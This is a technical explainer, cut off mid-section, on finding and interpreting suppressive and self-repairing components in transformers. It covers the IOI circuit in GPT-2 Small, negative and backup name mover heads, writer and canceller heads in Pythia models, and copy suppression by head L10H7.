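# Suppressive and Self-Correcting Components in Transformers: How to Find, Measure and Interpret Them

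## How a transformer's parts are measured, and the circuit most studies use

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The network has many small components arranged in layers, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each one does. Two kinds of component make this harder. Suppressive components lower a prediction that other components raise. Self-correcting components change their output when an earlier component is removed, which makes up for some of the loss.

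GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has both suppressive and self-correcting components. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary", and three of its attention heads visibly write that name into the output. Yet when Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the right name and the wrong one changed by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Two other heads write against the right name, and deleting either of them improves the answer. Ranking parts by the damage their removal does would therefore underrate the heads that produce the answer, and might make the two opposing heads look like faults.

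### The residual stream and what adds to it

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the transformer that most later work uses. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Every later part reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. No part overwrites the stream, so the final vector at position $k$ is a plain sum:

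$$r_k = \sum_i C^i_k$$

Here $C^i_k$ is what component $i$ added at position $k$, and the token's starting vector counts as one of the components. A component can remove something from the stream only by adding its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that do this. Some neurons had output weights pointing strongly against their input weights, and some attention heads seemed to write the negative of what they read.

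Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and no other part of a transformer does. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At position $i$ a head writes

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ (either $i$ itself or an earlier position) and $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to $j$. The QK circuit, which combines the head's "query" and "key" matrices, compares the stream at $i$ with the stream at each available position and so sets the attention shares. In other words, it decides where the head looks. The OV circuit, the product $W_O W_V$, decides what the head writes about the place it looked at. Because these are separate, two heads can look at the same word while one raises its score and the other lowers it.

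In each layer, an MLP comes after the heads and works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the stream. If the fixed vector points away from some word, the neuron lowers that word's score when it is strongly active.

After the last layer, a normalisation step (LayerNorm in GPT-2, the simpler RMSNorm in many newer models) divides the stream by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix stores one direction per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that direction with the normalised stream gives the token's score, or logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

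Since every layer adds to the same stream, an analyst can also apply this last step early, a method called the logit lens. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did so after each layer of GPT-2 and found that the results mostly made sense. Early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and the guesses often came close to the final answer well before the last layer. nostalgebraist warned that the lens misses information in the stream that is not yet in the form of a prediction. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the lens showed the second "plasma" only in the last few layers, though the model must have stored the word in some other form until then.

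### Direct effect and total effect

The unembedding step works just as well on the output of a single component. Let $u_R$ and $u_W$ be the unembedding directions of the right and the wrong answer. The direct effect of component $i$ on the logit difference is

$$DE_i = \frac{(u_R - u_W)\cdot C^i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the divisor from the final normalisation, held at the value it had in the actual run. With $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effects of all the components add up to the model's logit difference, apart from a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the derivation. A suppressive component shows up here as a negative number.

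The direct effect leaves out everything a component does by supplying information to later components. The total effect takes that in:

$$TE_i = LD(\text{component } i \text{ altered, all later parts recomputed}) - LD(\text{normal run})$$

with $LD$ for the logit difference. Note the sign. If no later part reacted, removing a component with a direct effect of +3 would give a total effect of −3. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected removal to do at least that much damage, because it might also break something downstream. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters, built on the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla, on short factual prompts. For most prompts and layers they found the opposite: removing a layer cost less than the layer's direct effect. Later layers had changed their own outputs in a way that offset the loss, which is the behaviour researchers call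 self-repair.

The logit difference is the usual measure of both effects. It doesn't change when a component raises every name's logit equally, so it isolates the choice between the names. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, unlike probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the same increase of 2 logits can add 1 percentage point of probability or 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect components that work against the answer. However, a change that simply damages the model may lower the wrong name's logit and look like an improvement, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

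### Removing a part, and swapping parts between runs

To ablate a component is to put something else in place of its output, and the result depends on what goes in.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero has no special meaning to the model, and later parts may rely on the component's usual output as a roughly constant input. Perhaps for this reason, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) got noisy results from zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is writing, but keeps information that doesn't, such as the fact that it is writing a name. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other text. The replacement is then something the component really produces, but a single replacement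 may be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues drew on 15 alternative prompts and still saw large differences between replacements.

The choice of ablation method also affects the divisor $\sigma$ in the final normalisation. A smaller $\sigma$ amplifies everything left in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L11H2 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. $\sigma$ shrank on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

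Activation patching is a more deliberate version of resampling, in which the analyst picks a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in a chosen respect. Noising copies a component's corrupted output into the clean run. If this breaks the answer, the component was necessary. Denoising copies the component's clean output into the corrupted run. If this restores the answer, the component was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, noising one leaves the answer intact because the other still works, while denoising either one restores it. If the answer needs both heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

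A made-up model with three heads shows how much the measures can differ. Head A writes +3 towards the right name on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Heads N and B both come after A. Head N writes minus one third of A's output. Head B writes 1.5 minus half of A's output on the clean prompt, and 0 on the corrupted prompt, where it has no name to copy.

| Run | A | N | B | Logit difference |
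|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean, A removed | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clean, N removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean, B removed | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean, A and B removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Head A has a direct effect of +3, but removing it has a total effect of only −0.5, because N stops subtracting and B starts adding. Removing N improves the answer by 1. Head B shows no direct or total effect until A is removed, and then it produces the whole answer. Noising A has an effect of −0.5, the same as removing it, while denoising A restores 2.

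*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a real head, L9H9, one of the three GPT-2 Small heads that write the correct name. Denoising L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the logit difference by 0.294.

### The indirect object task and its circuit

Those figures come from a task that Wang and colleagues built, indirect object identification (IOI). Each sentence names two people, then mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and the next word should be the other person's name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject. S1 and S2 stand for John's first and second mention, and END for the last word of the prompt. The sentences came from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, 100 first names, and short lists of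 places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

The ablation used a second set of sentences, from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and none is the obvious answer. Replacing a head's output with its average over these sentences, computed separately for each template, removes the information the task needs but preserves the grammar.

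They then searched for the circuit, meaning the set of heads and connections that carries out the task (a different sense from "QK circuit"). They worked backwards from the logits using a technique they called path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on a three-name sentence and freezes all the other heads at their original values. The change can then reach its destination only through the stream and the MLP layers. When the destination is the final stream, this measures the head's direct effect, in a slightly wider sense than the formula above because it includes any response from the MLP layers. After finding the heads that wrote the answer, they looked for the heads that fed those, and continued backwards in the same way. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

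| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At S2, look back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the subject's name onto the token after S1 |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At S2, use that copied information to find the earlier mention, and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At END, read the signal from S2 and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
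| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, look at the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | At END, look at the same name and write against it |
| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over the name movers' role after their removal |

The model thus detects the repeated name, shifts attention away from it and copies the other name. The evidence is strongest for the copying step. The name movers gave the indirect object an average of 0.59 of their attention. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

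Direct effects alone don't capture what the S-inhibition heads do, because these heads influence where the name movers attend. They do this with two signals, one for the position of the subject's first mention and a weaker one for the name itself. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried both signals reversed changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right one had.

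The circuit does not explain what the MLP layers do. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads evidently depend on MLP processing.

### How the negative and backup heads came to light

The negative heads appeared in the first round of path patching. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had much direct effect on the logits. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 sharply raised it. These last two, the negative heads, attended to names in the same way as the name movers, but their OV circuits had the opposite effect. With the sign of the OV output flipped, they passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. With only the circuit's heads active and L11H10 already removed, removing L10H7 too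 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads help the model to hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They also saw the two heads suppress the correct next token on repeated strings of random tokens, so the behaviour was not limited to sentences about Mary and John. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later defined negative heads as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. They traced most of what L10H7 does to copy suppression, in which the head reduces the model's confidence in a word that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text.

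Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers, since most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. They knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the task to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and got a different ranking. Heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative heads lowered the answer less than before, and one of them, L10H7, now raised it. They gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads that now raised the answer with an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group.

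The eight backup heads behave differently from one another, and the researchers called the choice of eight arbitrary. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like ordinary name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 attends more to the subject's first mention, and L9H7 attends to the second. "Backup" therefore describes what a head did in one experiment, not a shared mechanism. The experiment had to remove all three name movers together because, when any one was removed, the other two still worked.

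Wang and colleagues suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards robustness. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in their 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without it.

### Comparing numbers across studies

Most research on suppression and repair uses this circuit, but the studies start from different baselines. Wang and colleagues measured a starting margin of 3.56, which fell by 5% when they removed the three name movers. Gong and colleagues removed the same three heads from the same model, but their margin started at 2.57 and changed by 0.28, or about 11%.

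Part of the difference comes from the ablation method. Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over three-name sentences, Gong and colleagues replaced it with zeros, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced it with the head's output on one matching three-name sentence. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. If the prompt only swaps the two names, one name still occurs twice, so heads that detect repetition show little effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically with this kind of corruption, with a rank correlation of 0.919. The correlation fell to 0.509 with three-name sentences.

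The wording of the clean prompts can matter even more. When Wang and colleagues added a short sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the wrong name scored higher than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small on its IOI prompts. The original 99.3% only requires the right name to beat the wrong one, while accuracy usually requires it to beat every other token in the vocabulary, so the two figures may not conflict. Similarly, a change of 0.3 in the logit difference means little without the baseline, the prompts and the replacement value. Comparing heads within one study is much safer than comparing the same head across two studies.

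## Finding components that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues found the two negative heads of GPT-2 Small because they measured whether each head raised or lowered the right answer's score, as well as by how much. Ranking heads by the size of the effect alone would have mixed these two with the name movers, which raise the score, and searching only for helpful heads would have missed them.

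The same approach works as a general search. The first step is to score every component by its direct effect on the right answer minus its direct effect on a wrong one, keeping the sign of each score. The second is to intervene on each candidate to check that it moves the answer in that direction. The third is to settle the list of roles before testing it on new prompts. New prompts are needed because a model has hundreds of heads, so some will look harmful on any given sample by chance, and removing those heads will tend to improve results on that sample. The last step is to repeat the test on other tasks, because a head may lower the right answer in one task and raise it in another.

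### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) applies this whole procedure to three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt shows four pairs of numbers labeled A or B, then a fifth pair for the model to label. In "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," pairs that add up to more than 7 get an A, so the answer is A. The "hierarchical" rules depend on whether the first number, the second number or the sum is large, or whether the two numbers are equal. The "modular" rules depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The three models and two rule families give six settings.

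The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of natural logarithm). It equals the logit difference, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same number.

To screen the heads, Wang computed each head's direct effect on 192 prompts, then subtracted its average direct effect when the example labels were shuffled. A head that favours B whatever the examples show should score about zero. Wang kept the heads with statistically significant scores and added the 20 to 27 heads with the largest raw direct effects of either sign. This gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting.

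The second step used 200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair end with the same query, but their examples follow different rules. Wang intervened on one head's direct route to the output and measured how far the score moved from its value on the corrupted prompt towards its value on the clean one:

$$d_h = \text{average over pairs of } \frac{R^{\text{direct}}_h - R^{\text{corrupted}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corrupted}}}$$

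A value of 0.2 means that this head alone moves the score a fifth of the way to the clean result, and a negative value means that it moves the score away from it. Wang used only pairs where the clean score was at least half a nat higher, because dividing by a tiny gap would make the ratio erratic. That left 96 to 121 pairs per setting.

Heads with a significant effect of 0.05 or more were labeled "writers", and heads at −0.05 or below were labeled "cancellers". The six settings gave 54 writer and 27 canceller labels. Fewer distinct heads are involved, because a head can have a role in both tasks. For example, L11H4 of the 410M model is a canceller in both, with effects of −0.22 and −0.19.

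With the roles fixed, Wang zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting. Removing the cancellers raised the score in all six settings, by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the writers lowered the score by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. The 410M model on the hierarchical task is the clearest case:

| Heads removed | Change in score, zero ablation | Change in score, mean ablation | Accuracy, zero ablation |
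|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 54.6% |
| 8 writers | −0.25 | −0.34 | 49.4% |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| All 14 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 57.6% |

Zero-ablating all fourteen heads together leaves the average score unchanged because the two groups have sizeable opposite effects that cancel. An analyst who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the heads have nothing to do with the task. The effects don't fully cancel under mean ablation, which lowers the score by 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The finding that the two groups have opposite effects is more robust, because it holds in every setting under both kinds of ablation.

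The accuracy gains need more caution because these models are bad at the task. If the numbers and rules are evenly distributed, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. None of the intact models beats those figures, and removing the cancellers raises accuracy above them in only two of the six settings. Some of the gain might therefore come from the models choosing one label more often, not from applying the rule better.

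For the strongest canceller in each setting, most of the suppression depends on what the head reads from the prompt, so a fixed preference for one label can't fully explain it. When Wang left the head's attention shares alone but shuffled the content they applied to, the head lost 52% to 83% of its negative direct effect.

The roles carried over from one rule family to the other in all three models, but not always to different kinds of task. Wang tested the 410M model's groups on prompts that ask for a country's capital or a word's opposite. Removing the hierarchical cancellers still raised the right answer's logit on capitals, but lowered it by 1.56 on opposites, so heads that lowered the right answer in one task were supporting it in another.

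According to Wang's list of heads, the 410M model's three modular cancellers are all among its six hierarchical cancellers. Removing just those three had almost no effect on opposites (+0.03), so the large loss must involve the other three heads, L10H8, L13H1 and L19H15, either alone or in combination with the first three.

### Ranking by size, or keeping only the positive scores

Wang tested a ranking that ignores sign by listing the 20 heads with the largest mean-ablation effects in either direction in each setting. On the hierarchical task, these lists contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. The same method therefore selected mostly harmful heads on one task and mostly helpful heads on the other, with no indication in the ranking of this difference.

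Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found a similar problem with much smaller components. Oskin treated each MLP neuron and each attention head channel (64 per head in GPT-2 Small) as a separate component, removed the top-ranked ones, and divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. In a model Oskin trained with GPT-2 Small's architecture, removing the top 64 components gave a ratio of 5.5 with ranking by signed contribution and 3.2 with ranking by absolute size. The absolute ranking includes components with large negative contributions, and removing those can raise the logit that the test is meant to lower.

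Keeping only the positive scores causes a different error. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit, another subtracts 5 and a third adds 1. The first appears to explain most of the result, even though the second cancels it. To measure how much this matters, Oskin counted the components needed to reach 90% of a prediction's total. For the same predictions and scores, the median was 53 with the signed total, 11,974 with the total of the positive contributions, and 23,971 with the total of absolute values.

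The signed total has a weakness too, because a share of it means little when it is close to zero or negative. In another copy of the model, trained from a different random start, four attention channels wrote large constants at every position. These constants made the total negative in 39% of one set of test cases, although this copy's predictions were as confident as those of the other copies. Subtracting each component's average output reduced this to 3%.

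### What the sevenfold ratio counts

Oskin ran the signed count on 18 models, six trained for the study and twelve from other developers. At the median, the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit add up to seven times the net support for it, meaning support minus opposition. Oskin calls this net "the mass carrying it" in the abstract and makes the meaning clear in the body of the paper. If opposition were seven times total support, the model would never predict the token.

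If the net is 1 and opposition is 7, support must be 8, so opposition is about 88% of support. In the GPT-2-sized model, opposition was 20 times the net, or about 95% of support. In both cases, support and opposition are large totals that nearly cancel. Both figures are for tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least 0.3, whether or not they were right.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how many components specialise in suppression. Oskin tested this with pairs of text positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. If models had circuits for rejecting a particular candidate, the token that lost at one of these positions should face unusually strong opposition there. But in six models, opposition to the losing token was 86% to 96% of its support, about the same as the 87% to 97% for another plausible candidate at the same position.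 For a random token, opposition and support were about equal.

In the GPT-2-sized model, about three quarters of this mass on both sides came from each component's average output, which is the same at every position and so doesn't depend on the text.

These results don't rule out specialised suppressors such as L10H7, because Oskin added up tens of thousands of small contributions on ordinary text, and one head's effect on repeated words could easily be too small to notice in such a total. Finding such suppressors requires tests aimed at particular heads and neurons.

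### Heads that work against copying

Researchers studying induction heads were the first to notice components that lower the right answer's score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, looks back to the token that followed the current token last time and raises its score. McDougall and colleagues report that the same researchers also found "anti-copying prefix search" heads, which look back to that token in the same way but lower its score.

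McDougall and colleagues then compared heads across several model architectures. Among heads that suppressed copying on both random tokens and IOI sentences, those with strong effects on one kind of text tended to have strong effects on the other. L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on both tests. A head that seems to be part of a circuit for names may therefore have a much more general role.

Heads of this kind can also look as if they favour the truth. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat the false statement ("Indonesian") or recall the fact ("English"). In GPT-2, the heads that most favoured the fact were L10H7 and L11H10, the two negative heads of the IOI circuit. The heads that most favoured the false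 statement included all three of the circuit's name movers.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen et al., 2025) repeated these experiments. Multiplying L10H7 and L11H10's attention to the false word by five raised the number of factual answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. This could mean either that the heads suppress falsehoods or that they suppress anything the model is about to copy.

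To separate the two explanations, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in the prompt with the true one. Strengthening the heads then reduced the number of correct answers. With the attention multiplied by ten, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B gave the correct word less than 70% of the time, even though the prompt had just stated it. This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general. Another result also supports this explanation. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer. At a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of those cases but only 23% of the others, so much of the apparent recall was probably copying from another part of the prompt.

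A signed average can also hide a head's effects, because positive and negative scores cancel. In the larger model, Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favours the false statement when the answer is a location and the fact when it is a language. Its average score over the dataset is only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A search based on averages would miss this head. Checking the spread of the scores and breaking them down by prompt type can help find heads like it.

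### Suppression neurons

An analyst can look for suppressive neurons without running any prompts. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its approximate effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found many neurons that barely affect most tokens but clearly lower the logits of one related group, such as tokens containing an open parenthesis. These neurons are identifiable because their effects have high kurtosis, meaning a few are extreme, and negative skew, meaning the extreme ones are mostly negative.

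In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starts, the neurons that this test identified as promoting a group of tokens became more common after the middle of the network. The number of suppression neurons rose sharply right at the end. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern.

Surprisingly, these neurons are most active when the next token is the kind they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for instance, fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they work together with the neurons promoting years to produce a better-calibrated estimate. If we measured the suppression neuron only on texts where a year comes next, it would look like an error.

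In many newer models, the method must also check the sign of each neuron's activation, because the weights alone don't determine whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the right answer. In GPT-2, a strongly active neuron adds its output vector with a positive sign. The gated MLPs of models such as Llama can also multiply that vector by a large negative number, which turns suppression into promotion. Oskin found that 48% of the components carrying a prediction in Llama-3.2-1B, and 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, had negative activations.

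### Sorting heads automatically

Most of the methods so far need a pair of answers to compare or carefully matched prompts. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, need only a set of texts. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), then adjust all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

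$$-\sum \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where $y$ is the correct continuation of prompt $x$. The second term applies a slight pressure, towards open gates if $\lambda$ is positive and towards closed ones if it is negative. Without it, an open gate would be ambiguous, since the head might be useful or might simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice, once with each pressure. A facilitating head stays on both times, an interfering head goes off both times, and an irrelevant head follows the pressure.

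Nam and colleagues tried this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using grammar, common-sense and mathematics problems and ten random seeds for each pairing of model and task. Depending on the pairing, 14% to 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but no more than 1.3% did so in all ten. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a head is harmful. Their ablation check doesn't settle whether it is, because they switched heads on and off in the gated network, where many other heads were already turned down.

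The labels also need care. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, borrowed the method and its three names but attached two of the names to different results:

| Gate under pressure to close | Gate under pressure to open | Nam and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Facilitating | Facilitating |
| Off | On | Irrelevant | Interfering |
| Off | Off | Interfering | Irrelevant |

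The later paper calls a head "interfering" if the model doesn't need it, which is not evidence that the head lowers the right answer, so the two papers' counts of interfering heads are not comparable.

### How the comparison and the readout set the sign

Ren and colleagues also changed the target to the model's own answer. They sorted multiple-choice answers by whether the model was right and whether it was confident, then fitted the gates in each group. Among the confident mistakes, a "facilitating" head supports the wrong answer, so it would probably have a negative score if the target were the right answer.

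Even with the right answer as the target, a negative logit difference can mean either that the component lowers the right answer's logit or that it raises the wrong one's. Wang's two-label score can't separate these cases, because lowering A by 1 changes the score as much as raising B by 1. For capitals and opposites, Wang switched to the right answer's logit alone. The reversal on opposites therefore involved both a new task and a new measure, and Wang notes that separating their effects would require further experiments.

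A single logit can also mislead, because removing components usually shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation, which can change many logits at once. Oskin compared the predicted token's raw logit with its margin over the strongest competitor. In GPT-2, the two measures gave opposite results for whether a removal helped or hurt in 39% of cases at the typical number of components removed, and in 45% at the worst. Oskin prefers the margin, which, like the logit difference, is unaffected by adding the same amount to every logit.

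Average scores and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When Wang removed both groups from the 410M model on the modular task, the average score fell by 0.14 nats while accuracy rose by 8.4 points. This can happen when small gains correct narrowly wrong answers and large losses on other examples lower the average without changing any answers.

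## Working out what a suppressive head computes: copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses the right name in IOI sentences, the repeated token in random strings, and a false statement in the prompt. These effects alone don't explain what causes them, and they could reflect three separate abilities or one. McDougall and colleagues looked for a single rule and tested it on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages modeled on GPT-2's training data. The main figures are the same in their 2023 paper and its 2024 revision.

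The rule is copy suppression, and it has three steps. Suppose GPT-2 Small has read "All's fair in love and".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. L10H7, working at the word "and", attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes against the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers that word's score.

The model then predicts "war". With L10H7 ablated, it predicts "love" again. The head doesn't need to encode the proverb, because it only removes a bad candidate and other components supply the right one. Similarly, in a passage about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the earlier layers predict another "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess". L10H7 lowers the score for "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

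### Does the rule fit ordinary text?

McDougall and colleagues first measured how L10H7 affects the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next token. Removing only what the head writes directly to the output raised the loss by 0.0102, while removing only its influence on later components raised it by 0.0016. Explaining the direct route would therefore cover most of what the head does.

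They then took the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the loss, and sampled from them. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before L10H7, the model's ten most likely next tokens (according to the logit lens) included one that was already in the text.
- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
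- It was also one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three. This is good evidence that copy suppression is common where the head matters most. But the sample leaves out the other 95% of positions, and the result doesn't show that the head's weights implement the rule. McDougall and colleagues tested that by examining the weights directly.

### What the head writes

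To study L10H7's OV circuit without any prompts, they computed a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

From right to left, $W_E$ holds each token's starting vector, and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP layer. The expression includes $\text{MLP}_0$ because GPT-2 Small seems to use this layer's output to identify tokens. Deleting the starting vectors from the residual stream just after this layer slightly improved the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. $W_{OV}$ is L10H7's OV matrix, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits.

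Each column of the matrix gives the change in every token's logit when L10H7 attends to one token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that same token. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative of about 50,000 in its column, and for 98.86% it was in the most negative 5%.

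McDougall and colleagues found a similar result on real text. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. In the analysis of the weights, many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison" most, or attended to "Wrap" and suppressed "wrapping" most. Related words have similar vectors, which explains part of this, but McDougall and colleagues argue that the similarity is too small to explain all of it. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" is a more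 accurate name.

### Where the head looks

The second step of the rule is about attention, so the matching test uses the QK circuit:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here each row stands for a token the model is predicting, and its entries are the attention scores that L10H7 would give to every possible earlier token if the residual stream contained only that prediction. If the head attends to earlier copies of the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, and it was for 95.72% of rows.

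Another possible explanation is that L10H7 simply attends to earlier copies of the current token. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the direction that predicts "love" is closely related to the vector that represents "love" as an input. Under this explanation, L10H7 would attend from "and" to an earlier "and" in the proverb, regardless of what the model was predicting.

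To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction on the query side with the token's input representation after the first MLP. A plain matching head should do well on this version, but L10H7 did much worse. In a variant of the test that included the head's bias terms, the median rank of the matching token fell from 1st to between 60th and 80th. L3H0, one of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, showed the opposite pattern, ranking the matching token 2nd with the input representation and about 1,900th with the prediction. So L10H7 responds mainly to the token the model predicts next, unlike L3H0, which responds to the token that is present.

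### Deleting everything except copy suppression

These tests show that L10H7 can do copy suppression, but the head could do many other things as well. To measure how much of its work is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They call this copy-suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA.

The head's output at position $D$ is the sum of the vectors $r_S = A_{DS}\,W_{OV}\,x_S$ over the positions $S$ it attends to. CSPA changes this sum in two ways.

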